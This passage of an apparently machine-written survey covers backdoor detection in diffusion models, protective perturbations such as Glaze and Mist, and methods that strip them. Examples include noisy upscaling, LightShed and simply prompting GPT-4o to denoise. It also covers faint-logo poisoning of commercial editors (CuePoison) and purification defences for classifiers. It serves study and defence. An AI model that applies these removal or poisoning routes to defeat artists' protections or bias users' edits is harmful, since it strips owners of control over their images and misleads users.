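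A trigger may consist of several words or a rare combination of letters that is not in the list. Scanning single entries can still detect it because, as Liu and Zhang found, most fragments of a trigger and most words close to it also set off the backdoor. This imprecision also makes accidental activation more likely. An attacker could in principle train the model to respond normally to the fragments, as Zhai and colleagues did with BadT2I.

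The main practical problem is false alarms. At the rate of about one in ten that Liu and Zhang accepted, TokenScanner would flag over 700 of the more than 7,000 LoRA-based models in Hugging Face's review, even if all were harmless. A reviewer could save time by setting aside flagged words that match the special words the makers advertise, and generating a few test pictures for the rest.

### Photographs and merged models

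Noise checks and prompt checks do not suit models that take an image as input, because the trigger can be hidden in the image itself, as in the *Parasite* attack. DADet (2025) is designed for these models and detects both backdoors and adversarial perturbations by looking for abnormal behavior in the diffusion process. Detecting both makes sense for an image-editing website, whose operators cannot know whether an uploaded picture is dangerous on its own or only in combination with a tampered model. *Parasite* would be a demanding test for any such detector, because the attacker can choose a new target for every picture.

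Users also combine downloaded models, often by averaging their weights:

$$W = (1-m)\,W_A + m\,W_B.$$

If $W_B$ contains a backdoor, a share $m$ of the attacker's change carries over into the merged model. For example, an EvilEdit backdoor that moves the trigger 91% of the way to the target still moves it about 45% of the way after an equal merge with the clean original. DiffSafeMerge addresses this kind of inheritance. The halved backdoor may be too weak to work, or it may still work but fall below the threshold of a detector tuned on full-strength attacks. Anyone merging models should therefore check each one beforehand, while any backdoor is still at full strength, and then check the merged model.

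## Small image changes that disrupt editing and imitation, and their removal

A diffusion model with no backdoor can still fail when someone has deliberately altered its input. That person is usually an attacker when the target is an image classifier, but for image generators it is more often the owner of a picture, who wants to post a photograph or painting online without letting strangers edit it or copy its style. Copyright does little to protect style because it covers only specific works, according to the legal experts cited in TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness*.

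Researchers disagree about who the attacker is. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) notes that the designers of Glaze call imitation the attack, while the designers of Mist and Anti-DreamBooth call their own protections attacks. In this section, the image's owner adds a protective perturbation and a forger tries to get around it.

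### Misleading the encoder or the denoiser

Stable Diffusion compresses a picture with its encoder before the denoiser works on it, so the owner can aim at either part.

To mislead the encoder, the owner chooses another picture $y$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the encoder $E$ treat the owner's picture $x$ as if it were $y$:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert E(x+\delta) - E(y)\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \eta.$$

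The limit $\eta$ is the most that any single pixel value may change.

To mislead the denoiser, the owner looks for a change that makes the noise as hard as possible to predict:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \eta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\rVert^2, \qquad z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,E(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

This is the ordinary training loss. A developer adjusts the model's weights to lower it, and the owner adjusts the picture to raise it.

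The usual method for both problems is projected gradient descent. Each round moves every pixel value slightly up or down, whichever helps, and pulls it back if it has passed a set limit on its distance from the original. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, ran 100 rounds with steps of two brightness levels and a limit of 16, so a pixel value of 120 could end up anywhere from 104 to 136.

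PhotoGuard (2023) was the first protection against direct editing, according to *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025). One version targets the encoder and another targets the whole editing process. According to the same paper, direct editing is a greater risk than imitation because it takes little coding knowledge or computing power.

Glaze protects an artist's style by altering their pictures so that the encoder maps them to another style, such as a Munch to Van Gogh's. It ranks 50 styles by their distance from the artist's own and picks one at random between the 50th and 75th percentiles. A closer style would protect the artist poorly, and a more distant one would need a more visible change. Glaze then repaints each picture in the chosen style, uses the result as $y$, and limits the change to the original with the same perceptual penalty as Nightshade.

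Papers disagree about which part of the model Mist targets. Martin and colleagues say that it targets the denoiser, while Zheng, Xie and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion*, say that it targets both the encoder and the denoiser. Hönig and colleagues explain that the Mist project includes both kinds of protection. They tested the encoder version because they could not get the denoiser version to work as a robust protection.

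AdvDM uses the denoiser objective in its plain form. However, a forger usually fine-tunes the denoiser on the artist's pictures, which lowers the loss that the perturbations raised. Anti-DreamBooth tries to anticipate this fine-tuning by using a stand-in for the forger's model. According to *Fragile by Design*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, each round fine-tunes a copy of the stand-in on clean photographs, recalculates the perturbations to raise that copy's loss, and then trains the stand-in on the perturbed photographs.

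AdvDM, Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth work by disrupting the forger's training, so they do little against a ready-made editor that needs no training, as *NullEdit* (2026) points out. Such editors are now common. According to *VETO* (Grebe and Shakibania, 2026), a single model can take a person from one photograph and put them in a new scene.

### Why models that work on pixels are harder to mislead

Both objectives above contain the encoder, even the one aimed at the denoiser. *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) tested diffusion models that work directly on pixels and so have no encoder. Across a wide range of methods and network designs, perturbations that disrupted latent models failed on these pixel models, even when Xue and Chen computed them with full access to the pixel model.

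The difference probably comes from when each model adds noise. A pixel model adds noise directly to the perturbed image, which drowns out the perturbation, as in purification, and its denoiser is trained to remove that kind of noise. A latent model encodes the image before adding noise. Stable Diffusion's encoder compresses 786,432 pixel values into 16,384 numbers, so a carefully chosen change across the whole picture can shift those numbers a long way. By the time the model adds noise, the latent already represents a different picture.

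An experiment by Zheng and colleagues fits this account. They ran Stable Diffusion backward from a picture to noise and then forward again, and measured how far the result was from the original. The error was 0.004 for clean pictures, 0.034 for pictures protected with Anti-DreamBooth, 0.056 for Mist and 0.669 for PID, which targets only the encoder.

Pixel models may not be completely resistant. A later paper, *Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2025), presents an attack built specifically for them. But for an owner with today's tools, the more pressing problem is that a forger can use a pixel model to clean the picture. Xue and Chen found that pixel models remove protections computed for latent models, so one pass through a pixel model can make a protected picture usable in Stable Diffusion.

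### Cleaning a protected picture

A forger removes the protective perturbation with the purification already described, which adds noise to a picture and then denoises it. *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?* (2023) reports that DiffPure, a purifier first built to protect classifiers, can neutralize these perturbations. But the pixel models behind DiffPure usually produce pictures of only 256 by 256 pixels, and enough noise to bury the perturbation also destroys details that the forger wants to keep.

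The same paper's solution is GrIDPure, which cuts a large picture into overlapping squares that fit the model, purifies each one lightly several times, and blends each result with the previous version.

Zheng and colleagues tested both purifiers against five protections. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on four pictures of each of 100 people, taken from two collections of face photographs. Their own purifier, UDAP, adjusts a picture's latent until the model can run it to noise and back accurately. The table shows, for one collection, the share of generated pictures in which a program could not find a face. For unprotected photographs the share was 9%.

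| Protection | No purification | DiffPure | GrIDPure | UDAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 87% | 24% | 21% | 14% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 55% | 14% | 11% | 9% |
| Mist | 12% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Anti-Diffusion | 59% | 46% | 33% | 22% |
| MetaCloak | 73% | 54% | 48% | 24% |

Finding a face is a crude test. Mist seems useless by this measure, but its pictures did get worse, with an FID of 273 against 142 for clean photographs. The last two protections are designed for greater robustness, and they held up against the older purifiers. After DiffPure, more than half of the MetaCloak pictures still had no recognizable face. UDAP cut that share to 24%, removing much of the protection but not all of it.

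A forger may not need a diffusion model to remove these perturbations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues smoothed photographs with two ordinary filters from OpenCV, a free image-processing library. They report that none of four protections against DreamBooth still worked after filtering or purification. The perturbations also tend to leave visible stripes, so a forger can see that there is something to remove.

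### Do the tools protect artists?

Hönig and colleagues tested tools that artists use to protect their work from imitation. They applied Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth to 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They then tried to imitate each artist by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures with a standard script and generating pictures from ten prompts per artist.

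Researchers tried four ways around the protections: adding Gaussian noise to the images, DiffPure, an improved version of IMPRESS, and "noisy upscaling". IMPRESS is an earlier method that looks for an image the encoder and decoder can reproduce faithfully. Noisy upscaling, the most effective of the four, adds noise and then runs a model that enlarges small images. The model was trained on noisy images and takes the noise level as an input, so it removes the perturbation along with the added noise. Upscaling without adding noise left the perturbation in place.

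Paid raters compared each forgery with one made from the same artist's unprotected work, with five raters per pair. Some judged quality and others style. A score of 50% would mean that protection made no difference, and a score near 0% that it worked.

Noisy upscaling had a median score above 40% against every tool. Glaze protected artists poorly even when the forger did nothing to remove it. Raters preferred 30% of those forgeries to the ones made from unprotected art, whereas the original Glaze study implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences between their fine-tuning script and the one Glaze's designers used, and artists cannot control which script a forger uses.

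They also let the forger pick the best of the four methods for each picture, and the resulting forgeries beat those made from unprotected art. This comparison slightly favors the forger, because the unprotected version got only one attempt, but the basic result does not depend on it.

A few artists were much safer than the rest. They were mostly the ones whose style the model copied badly even from unprotected pictures, so the tools contributed little to their safety. An artist has no way to check which group she belongs to. The raters were not artists, because most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part. Hönig and colleagues defend using non-artists on the grounds that an imitator would be selling to ordinary buyers.

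### Removal by learning and removal by asking

LightShed (2025) detects and removes protective perturbations. Because the protection tools are public, a forger can run them on any pictures to collect pairs of clean and protected versions. LightShed trains an autoencoder on these pairs to ignore the subject and reconstruct only the perturbation. If the reconstruction contains enough information to suggest a real perturbation, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the reconstruction from it. Martin and colleagues report that it works on several families of protection, including Glaze and Nightshade, and on pictures with more than one protection.

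Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...*, asked whether removing protections requires specialized methods. They gave protected pictures to ordinary image models with a prompt such as "Denoise the image", without any further training. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator and four open models, ranging from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX, a 12-billion-parameter transformer. They used the same approach in eight case studies covering six protections, several of which were watermarks.

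In one case study, the researchers used FLUX to clean 19 Van Gogh paintings protected by Mist, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results. A classifier judged which artist's style the generated pictures matched. Van Gogh was among its top three guesses for 1.3% of pictures when the paintings were not cleaned, 48.2% after INSIGHT, a specialized attack, and 74.6% after FLUX. Even after FLUX, he was its first guess for only 4.1% of pictures. Without a figure for unprotected paintings, it is hard to say how much of the style was recovered.

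The comparison with LightShed is weak evidence that LightShed fails, because it rests on a small user study of cat pictures with 15 participants, plus 6 more in a follow-up. Participants preferred GPT-4o's results to those of LightShed and noisy upscaling in 87% to 100% of pairs when judging how well the picture fit the subject. They also rated pictures from the LightShed-cleaned set worse than pictures from unprotected photographs in over 85% of pairs. But pictures from photographs that still had Mist's protection were not significantly worse than those from unprotected photographs. With about 20 pairs per condition, either the study was too small to detect Mist's effect or Mist had little effect to remove. GPT-4o's results are still impressive, since participants preferred more than 80% of them even to the pictures from unprotected photographs.

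Pleimling and colleagues also tried eight prompts in each of their first four case studies and kept the one with the best measured outcome. A forger who can't measure the outcome may do somewhat worse.

### Purify Once, Edit Freely

Zhao and colleagues studied editing with more pictures and a stricter comparison. They used 2,100 editing tasks on portraits, objects and animals to compare six protections: PhotoGuard, AdvDM, Mist, SDS (a faster way to attack the denoiser), and two designed for inpainting, AdvPaint and *DiffusionGuard* (2024). They computed every perturbation for the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and limited changes to 16 brightness levels.

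Their strongest purifier, EditorClean, uses FLUX to complete a side-by-side image. The protected image goes on the left with a little added noise, and FLUX generates the same scene on the right without the noise. They trained a LoRA for this in about four hours on some 2,000 unprotected images. EditorClean takes about a minute to clean an image.

The table shows how far edits of the treated pictures were from edits of the clean originals, measured by FID.

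| Protection | No purification | JPEG compression | GrIDPure | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 69.9 | 47.4 | 38.7 | 33.9 |
| AdvDM | 60.4 | 49.8 | 41.9 | 24.5 |
| Mist | 71.8 | 47.2 | 38.4 | 29.9 |
| SDS | 42.6 | 38.9 | 34.1 | 22.2 |
| AdvPaint | 78.8 | 37.6 | 36.4 | 21.1 |
| DiffusionGuard | 53.5 | 28.7 | 37.4 | 19.9 |

When the researchers compressed a clean picture as JPEG and then edited it, the score was already 14.4, so a purification method need not reach zero. EditorClean came fairly close to what any harmless change would give. Against DiffusionGuard, plain JPEG compression did better than GrIDPure.

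The test favored the protections by applying them at a strength that visibly changed the pictures. The average perceptual distance was above 0.38, compared with Nightshade's limit of 0.07.

Zhao and colleagues blame the protections' failure on the poor transfer of perturbations between models, but their results show that transfer depends on how different the models are. The protections worked nearly as well on Stable Diffusion 2.0 as on 1.5. PhotoGuard, for example, scored 67.5 on 2.0 and 69.9 on 1.5. Hönig and colleagues note that versions 1.5 and 2.1 share an encoder, and a shared encoder would explain why the protections carried over. The protections failed when the forger first used a model from another family.

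A perturbation that does not transfer to another classifier is only a failed attack, but when a protective perturbation does not transfer to another generator, a forger can get a clean copy of the picture, because that generator redraws the scene without the perturbation. Zhao and colleagues point out that an ordinary user can also remove the protection by accident, by running the picture through a newer editor without knowing it is protected.

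### The designers' replies

When IMPRESS claimed to defeat Glaze, Glaze's designers objected that its evaluation used automatic scores instead of human judges, and that the method did badly on contemporary artists, whose work was less common in the model's training data. These objections were reasonable, and Hönig and colleagues designed their study to meet them. In that study, noisy upscaling scored 43.5% for contemporary artists and 42.2% for historical ones.

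New versions of both Glaze and Mist came out after the study. Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2 on one cartoon artist's work and found that the perturbations were more visible, but noisy upscaling still removed them. One artist is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the main study. The researchers told the tools' designers about their methods before publishing, and Glaze 2.1 then specifically targeted those methods. Nasyrov, Bach and Laube, in *Evaluating Glaze's Effectiveness*, tested version 2.1 against compression, scaling, blurring and sharpening, processing of the kind social media sites apply, and still found significant vulnerabilities.

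DiffusionGuard's designers concede that any operation that modifies the image may weaken the protection. Other methods try to account for the purifier when computing the perturbation. AntiPure, presented by Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, reduces the purifier's influence over fine detail and disrupts its denoising at different timesteps. Its perturbations still degraded the forger's results after passing through the purifiers they tested. Yang and colleagues call it a stress test, which is fair because a forger could use a different purifier.

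Pleimling and colleagues tried to defend against their own attack. They put a denoiser inside the loop that computes UnGANable's protective changes to face photographs, so that the changes had to survive denoising in every round. Only about 17% of the 17 test pictures resisted the attack. The calculation stopped making progress after four rounds.

Other methods change what the editor does with the picture. VETO targets recent editors that use attention to retrieve details from the source photograph. It spreads that attention evenly so that the editor can't pick out the details it needs. NullEdit and *Copying As Defense* (2026) are designed to make the editor return something close to the original instead of a garbled picture. *MIRAGE* (2026) targets the safety filter in front of a commercial editor rather than the generator. It perturbs the picture so that the filter wrongly flags it and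 the editor blocks any request to change it. This worked more than 88% of the time against several commercial services. The method depends on filters that their owners can retrain, and it does nothing against a forger who runs an open model at home.

All of these protections share a problem that better engineering does not fix, because the owner must choose the perturbation before the forger gets the picture and chooses how to remove it. If a new purifier appears next year, the owner can protect new pictures better but cannot recall those already published. Replacing them with stronger versions does not help much, because an internet archive may still have the weaker ones. Pleimling and colleagues describe this as having "only one chance" to protect an image.

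*PREEMPT* (2026) found that different tools' protection also wears off at different speeds as people edit a picture repeatedly, so two tools that seem equally strong after one edit may differ widely after several. Designers mostly report results after a single edit.

Weak protection can still be useful if it stops casual misuse, since many people who copy a picture will never try to remove the perturbation. This argument was stronger when removal took skill. Now that a forger can type a short request into a general-purpose image model, the tools mostly help against people who don't realize that the picture is protected, and even they may remove the perturbation by accident. Hönig and colleagues add that a tool can leave artists worse off if they trust it and post work that they would otherwise have withheld.

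### Faint logos that editors make visible

A small change to an input can also work against the person using the model. Slightly rewording a prompt can alter the picture or get a request past a safety filter. Sun and colleagues found that a faint mark in a photograph can bias the result of an edit.

Researchers shifted the color values inside the outline of a Mercedes-Benz logo by two levels out of 255, making a mark that is very hard to see, and gave the pictures to the commercial editor Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the prompt asked for a car, the logo appeared in 45% of the edited pictures with plain backgrounds but only 1% of those with detailed backgrounds. When the prompt asked for a laptop, the logo appeared in 3% of the edited pictures.

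They then tested six marks, three of them real logos and three simple drawings such as a tornado. With a shift of five levels, volunteers did not notice 70% to 88% of the marks before editing. Among pictures whose marks went unnoticed, the mark appeared after editing an average of 46.7 percentage points more often than in pictures without it. A shift of ten levels was easier to see, and only 30% to 67% of the marks went unnoticed.

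These marks work almost in the opposite way to a protective perturbation. They are very faint drawings that the attacker does not compute against any model. An editor that is good at interpreting images picks them up and uses them to fill in what the user left open. This probably explains why they carry over to closed commercial systems and survive resizing, screenshots and a pass through another model's encoder and decoder. Detectors such as DADet, which look for abnormal behavior in the diffusion process, are poorly suited to finding them because the editor may be behaving normally.

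In the full attack, CuePoison, the victim downloads a tampered image generator that puts the faint mark into its pictures, then edits one of them with a legitimate commercial service. The generator added the mark to 84% of its pictures, and 48% of all its pictures ended up with the attacker's logo or shape after editing. However, Sun and colleagues tested only editing requests related to the mark, and the logo or shape would have appeared in some of these pictures without the attack. By volunteers' ratings, the attack raised the rate by 39.9 percentage points compared with editing without it. In about 64% of the successful cases, volunteers had not noticed the mark before editing.

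The harm in these tests is mild, mostly free advertising. The attack only influences details that the user did not specify, so it can change much less when someone asks for a red Toyota than when they ask for a car.

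## Purification as a defence for classifiers

Engineers used purification to protect image classifiers before forgers used it against artists. A company that classifies uploaded pictures automatically has to expect that attackers will alter some of them to cause errors. One defence is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on such pictures. It works best against the kinds of attack used in training, and the company has to repeat it for every classifier. Purification does not change the classifier. It cleans every incoming picture, whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

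### DiffPure step by step

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which combines a ready-made diffusion model with an ordinary classifier. The defender picks one timestep $t^*$ in advance. For each incoming picture, DiffPure then does three things:

1. It noises the picture to timestep $t^*$ in one jump, with the usual forward formula.
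2. It runs the reverse process from $t^*$ down to 0, adding fresh random noise along the way as DDPM does.
3. It passes the result to the classifier.

On CIFAR-10, the reverse process starts at timestep 75 or 100 instead of 1,000, so the denoiser still has most of the original image to work from.

The choice of $t^*$ matters a great deal. Take an attack that moves every pixel value by eight brightness levels. With the linear schedule from DDPM and pixels scaled from −1 to 1, the noise and the perturbation compare like this:

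| Timestep | Weight on the picture | Typical size of the noise | What is left of the perturbation | Noise divided by perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.7 |
| 36 | 0.992 | 0.127 | 0.062 | 2.0 |
| 75 | 0.969 | 0.247 | 0.061 | 4.1 |
| 150 | 0.888 | 0.460 | 0.056 | 8.3 |
| 500 | 0.280 | 0.960 | 0.018 | 55 |

At timestep 10 the noise is smaller than the perturbation. The denoiser removes only very faint noise at that step, so most of the perturbation reaches the classifier. At timestep 75 the noise is about four times as large as the perturbation. At timestep 500 the perturbation is negligible, but so little of a small picture survives that the denoiser has to generate much of it and may turn a deer into a horse.

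Nie and colleagues measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10. Adding noise up to timestep 100 instead of 75 raised robust accuracy under one attack from 77.4% to 81.4% but lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 91.0% to 89.0%. For 256×256 face images, they used timesteps as high as 400 or 500. Large images remain recognizable under more noise because many neighboring pixels show the same thing.

Comparing the noise and the perturbation one pixel at a time makes the defence look stronger than it is, though. Someone who has both the clean CIFAR-10 picture and the exact perturbation can subtract the clean picture from the noisy one, flip the sign of each value where the perturbation is negative, and add up all 3,072 values. At timestep 75, the perturbation contributes about 187 to the total, while the noise partly cancels itself out and typically contributes about 14. The two become equal only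 near timestep 500. The noise therefore hides the perturbation without erasing it, and the defence depends on a denoiser that does not rebuild it.

### Why the output should look natural

Nie and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect that it won't. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of natural pictures after noising to timestep $t$, and $q_t$ the same for attacked pictures. They proved that

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\,D_{KL}(p_t\,\Vert\,q_t) \le 0,$$

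where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Adding the same noise to both groups can only make them more alike. If they are nearly identical at $t^*$, then a reverse process that turns noisy natural pictures back into natural pictures must do nearly the same with noisy attacked ones.

The argument assumes an accurate denoiser. The denoiser was trained on noisy natural images, which does not guarantee good predictions on kinds of noisy images that were rare in its training data. The theorem also does not quantify how close the two distributions are at timestep 75.

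Even a perfect reverse process guarantees only a natural picture, which need not show the same thing as the original. *DensePure* (2022) describes the reverse process as drawing a sample from the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate $x_0$ is

$$p(x_0 \mid x_t) \;\propto\; p(x_0)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right).$$

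The factor $p(x_0)$ is larger for natural images, and the exponential is larger for images close to the input. With little noise, the denominator in the exponential is tiny, so closeness dominates and the purified image keeps the perturbation. With a lot of noise, closeness has little effect, and the result can be almost any natural image.

Nie and colleagues also bounded the distance between the purified picture $\hat x_0$ and the clean one. In the notation used here,

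$$\lVert \hat x_0 - x\rVert \;\le\; \lVert\delta\rVert + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\bar\alpha_{t^*}} - 1}\;C_1 + \tfrac12\ln\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\right) C_2,$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $C_1$ depends on the number of pixel values and the chosen probability, and $C_2$ limits how strongly the denoiser can push. The last two terms grow with $t^*$, so the bound is smallest when the defender does not purify at all. It explains why too much noise is harmful and gives no reason to add any. For CIFAR-10 at timestep 75 with 95% probability, the perturbation has a length of 3.5 and the middle term alone is about 21.

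Purification moves attacked images further from the clean originals. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, attacked CIFAR-10 images, purified them with DDPM sampling and measured their distance from the clean versions. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, purification raised the average distance from 1.08 to 3.64 and lowered structural similarity from 0.965 to 0.796. As a group, the purified images had a better FID than the attacked ones, which fits the idea that purification makes images more natural. But FID did not reliably predict which purifier was more robust.

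Their own explanation is that the purifier compresses small differences. When they fixed all the random draws and purified many slightly different versions of one picture, the versions' typical distance from their center fell from 1.00 to 0.24. A classifier that receives nearly the same output for every small change is harder to fool, even if that output is some way from the original. With fresh random draws, the distance rose to 3.28. This spread makes an attack harder to compute but does not necessarily make the classifier safer.

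### The scores that made DiffPure popular

Nie and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 70.6% on 512 CIFAR-10 test images, with changes of up to 8/255 and timestep 100. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same design and without extra training data reached 65.2%. The 70.6% figure is now out of date, because *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) and several later studies found much lower robustness with stronger attacks.

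DiffPure's appeal is clearer when defences are compared across different kinds of attack. A classifier trained to resist pixel changes of up to 8/255 kept 49.0% accuracy against them but only 4.8% against an attack that slightly bends the image. With DiffPure, which was not trained on either attack, accuracy was 70.0% and 55.0%.

In the original tests of DiffPure, Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one. Robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly. They attributed the drop to the loss of randomness, which suggests that the defence may be hard to attack mainly because each run produces a different result. They also acknowledged that DiffPure was too slow for real-time use and could not repair colour changes.

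### When the noise does most of the work

The same method can protect systems that recognize people by their voices. An attacker can add a faint disturbance to a recording so that the system accepts an impostor or rejects the real speaker. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, tested which half of purification stops this, adding noise or denoising. They ran AudioPure, a version of DiffPure for sound, with one step of noise, both with and without the denoising.

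The table shows the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often.

| Treatment of the recording | Error on genuine recordings | Error on attacked recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% |
| Noise, then denoising | 2.90% | 3.85% |
| Noise only | 2.80% | 4.05% |
| Scaling without noise | 1.25% | 69.35% |

Denoising reduced error on attacked recordings by only 0.2 percentage points and made processing about eleven times slower. Results were similar with two and three steps of noise. The attacker in this test knew the voice system but did not know about the purifier, so the table does not show how the purifier would do, with or without denoising, against someone who planned for it.

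Image purifiers may still need the denoiser, because image classifiers often cope badly with a little noise, while the voice system evidently copes well. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022), a denoiser that had learned to remove only light noise was tested on heavily noised CIFAR-10 pictures. It left so much noise behind that the classifier got 16% of them right. The same classifier got 72% right after a standard diffusion model had denoised the pictures.

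### Guided purification

A defender wants to add a lot of noise and still get the same picture back. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, tried to do this by steering the reverse process toward the input picture. Their method, GDMP, appeared in the same month as DiffPure.

At each step, GDMP takes the incoming picture $x_{adv}$, noises it to the current timestep and measures its distance $D$ from the picture under repair. It then shifts the average of the next denoising step by

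$$-\,s_t\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} D(x_t,\,x_{adv,t}),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the variance of that step and $s_t$ sets the strength of the pull. The logic is that the attacked picture is very close to the clean one, so staying near it keeps the content.

The obvious problem is that the incoming picture contains the perturbation, so a strong pull toward it would bring the perturbation back. GDMP therefore weakens the pull as the noise fades:

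$$s_t = \frac{3\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\gamma\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\;a,$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest change the attacker may make to a pixel value and $a$ is a constant chosen by trial. The fraction compares the noise with the perturbation. With the linear schedule, $s_t$ is about 13 times larger at timestep 36 than at timestep 1, where little noise remains to hide the perturbation.

GDMP also purifies the picture several times. In one test, Wang and colleagues ran four rounds, each to timestep 36. Relative to the picture's signal strength, the four rounds together add almost exactly as much noise variance as one round to timestep 75, but the denoiser restores the picture between rounds. Wang and colleagues found that several short rounds worked better than one long one, although too many made the picture drift.

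When the attacker knew only the classifier, GDMP kept 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with guidance and 88.7% without it. Guidance added little at these short settings, though it helped more at longer ones. Against an attack that approximately accounted for the purifier, GDMP kept 79.6%. Later work has cast doubt on these scores too. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports that Lee and Kim found GDMP most robust with no guidance.

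### From a score to a guarantee

Randomized smoothing also combines noise with classification, but its majority vote over many noisy copies of a picture comes with a proof. Let $\sigma$ be the size of the noise, $p_A$ the share of votes for the winning answer, and $p_B$ the share for the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proves that no change shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

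can alter the outcome. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28.

The proof considers the worst case. Suppose there are only two answers, and all the defender knows is that 90% of noisy copies get the right one. Shifting the picture by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all the classifiers that fit the 90% figure, the most fragile one splits the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its vote for the right answer falls to

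$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$, a shift of 0.2 reduces the vote to about 68%, and a shift of 0.32 reduces it to 50%, where the answer can flip. Every other classifier that starts with a 90% vote keeps at least as large a vote after the same shift, so the guarantee holds for any network.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, which keeps $p_A$ low. Researchers used to train special classifiers on noisy images. Carlini and colleagues instead put a ready-made diffusion model in front of a ready-made classifier and treated the pair as one classifier. The theorem allows this because it applies to any classifier, however it works internally.

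They only had to match the two kinds of noise. Smoothing adds noise to a picture at full strength, while diffusion also shrinks the picture. Multiplying the smoothed picture by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ makes the two agree at the timestep where

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}.$$

Noise of 0.25 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1 is 0.5 on the diffusion model's scale from −1 to 1. The formula then gives $\bar\alpha_t = 0.8$, which is about timestep 145 on the linear schedule.

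Carlini and colleagues denoised each copy in a single step. This gives a blurry picture, but classifiers were more accurate on the blurry pictures than on those from the ordinary multi-step process. That process adds fresh noise as it goes and fills in sharp details that were never in the original, so the result can be a convincing picture of something else. A deterministic sampler with 18 steps did better still, but it needed 35 runs of the denoiser for each copy.

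Training on every noise level, as is standard for diffusion models, also helped. A CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labelled 72% of the pictures denoised by a model trained this way, compared with 60% for a denoiser trained only at $\sigma = 0.5$.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, certified accuracy was 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. At a radius of 3, however, it was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best specially trained classifier. Carlini and colleagues attribute this weaker result to the model having to fill in more of the image with invented content when the noise is heavy.

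The "free" in their title needs a small qualification for CIFAR-10, where some of the gain came from a classifier trained on a much larger set of images. With a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 55.7%, below the 60.4% of the best earlier method without extra data. A little extra training on denoised images raised it to 63.8%.

DiffPure's 70.6% and this 71.1% look alike, but only the second is a guarantee. A better attack can reduce the first at any time.

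This guarantee covers only a very small radius. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over the whole picture moves each value by a third of one brightness level. The guarantee does not extend to DiffPure's setting, where the noise at timestep 75 corresponds to $\sigma = 0.127$ on the scale from 0 to 1. Even if all 100,000 votes agreed, the defender could certify a radius of only about 0.48 with 99.9% confidence, while an 8/255 attack on a CIFAR-10 picture can reach a length of 1.74.

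Certification is also slow. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 small images a second, so processing 100,000 noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 image takes about two minutes.

Later work has tried to get stronger guarantees from the same theorem. *DensePure* runs the reverse process several times on each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) adds guidance, as GDMP does, and keeps the guarantee by accounting for the extra information about the input that each guided step uses. The 2025 paper still describes smoothing as limited to small attacks and harmful to accuracy.

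### Cleaning a poisoned training set

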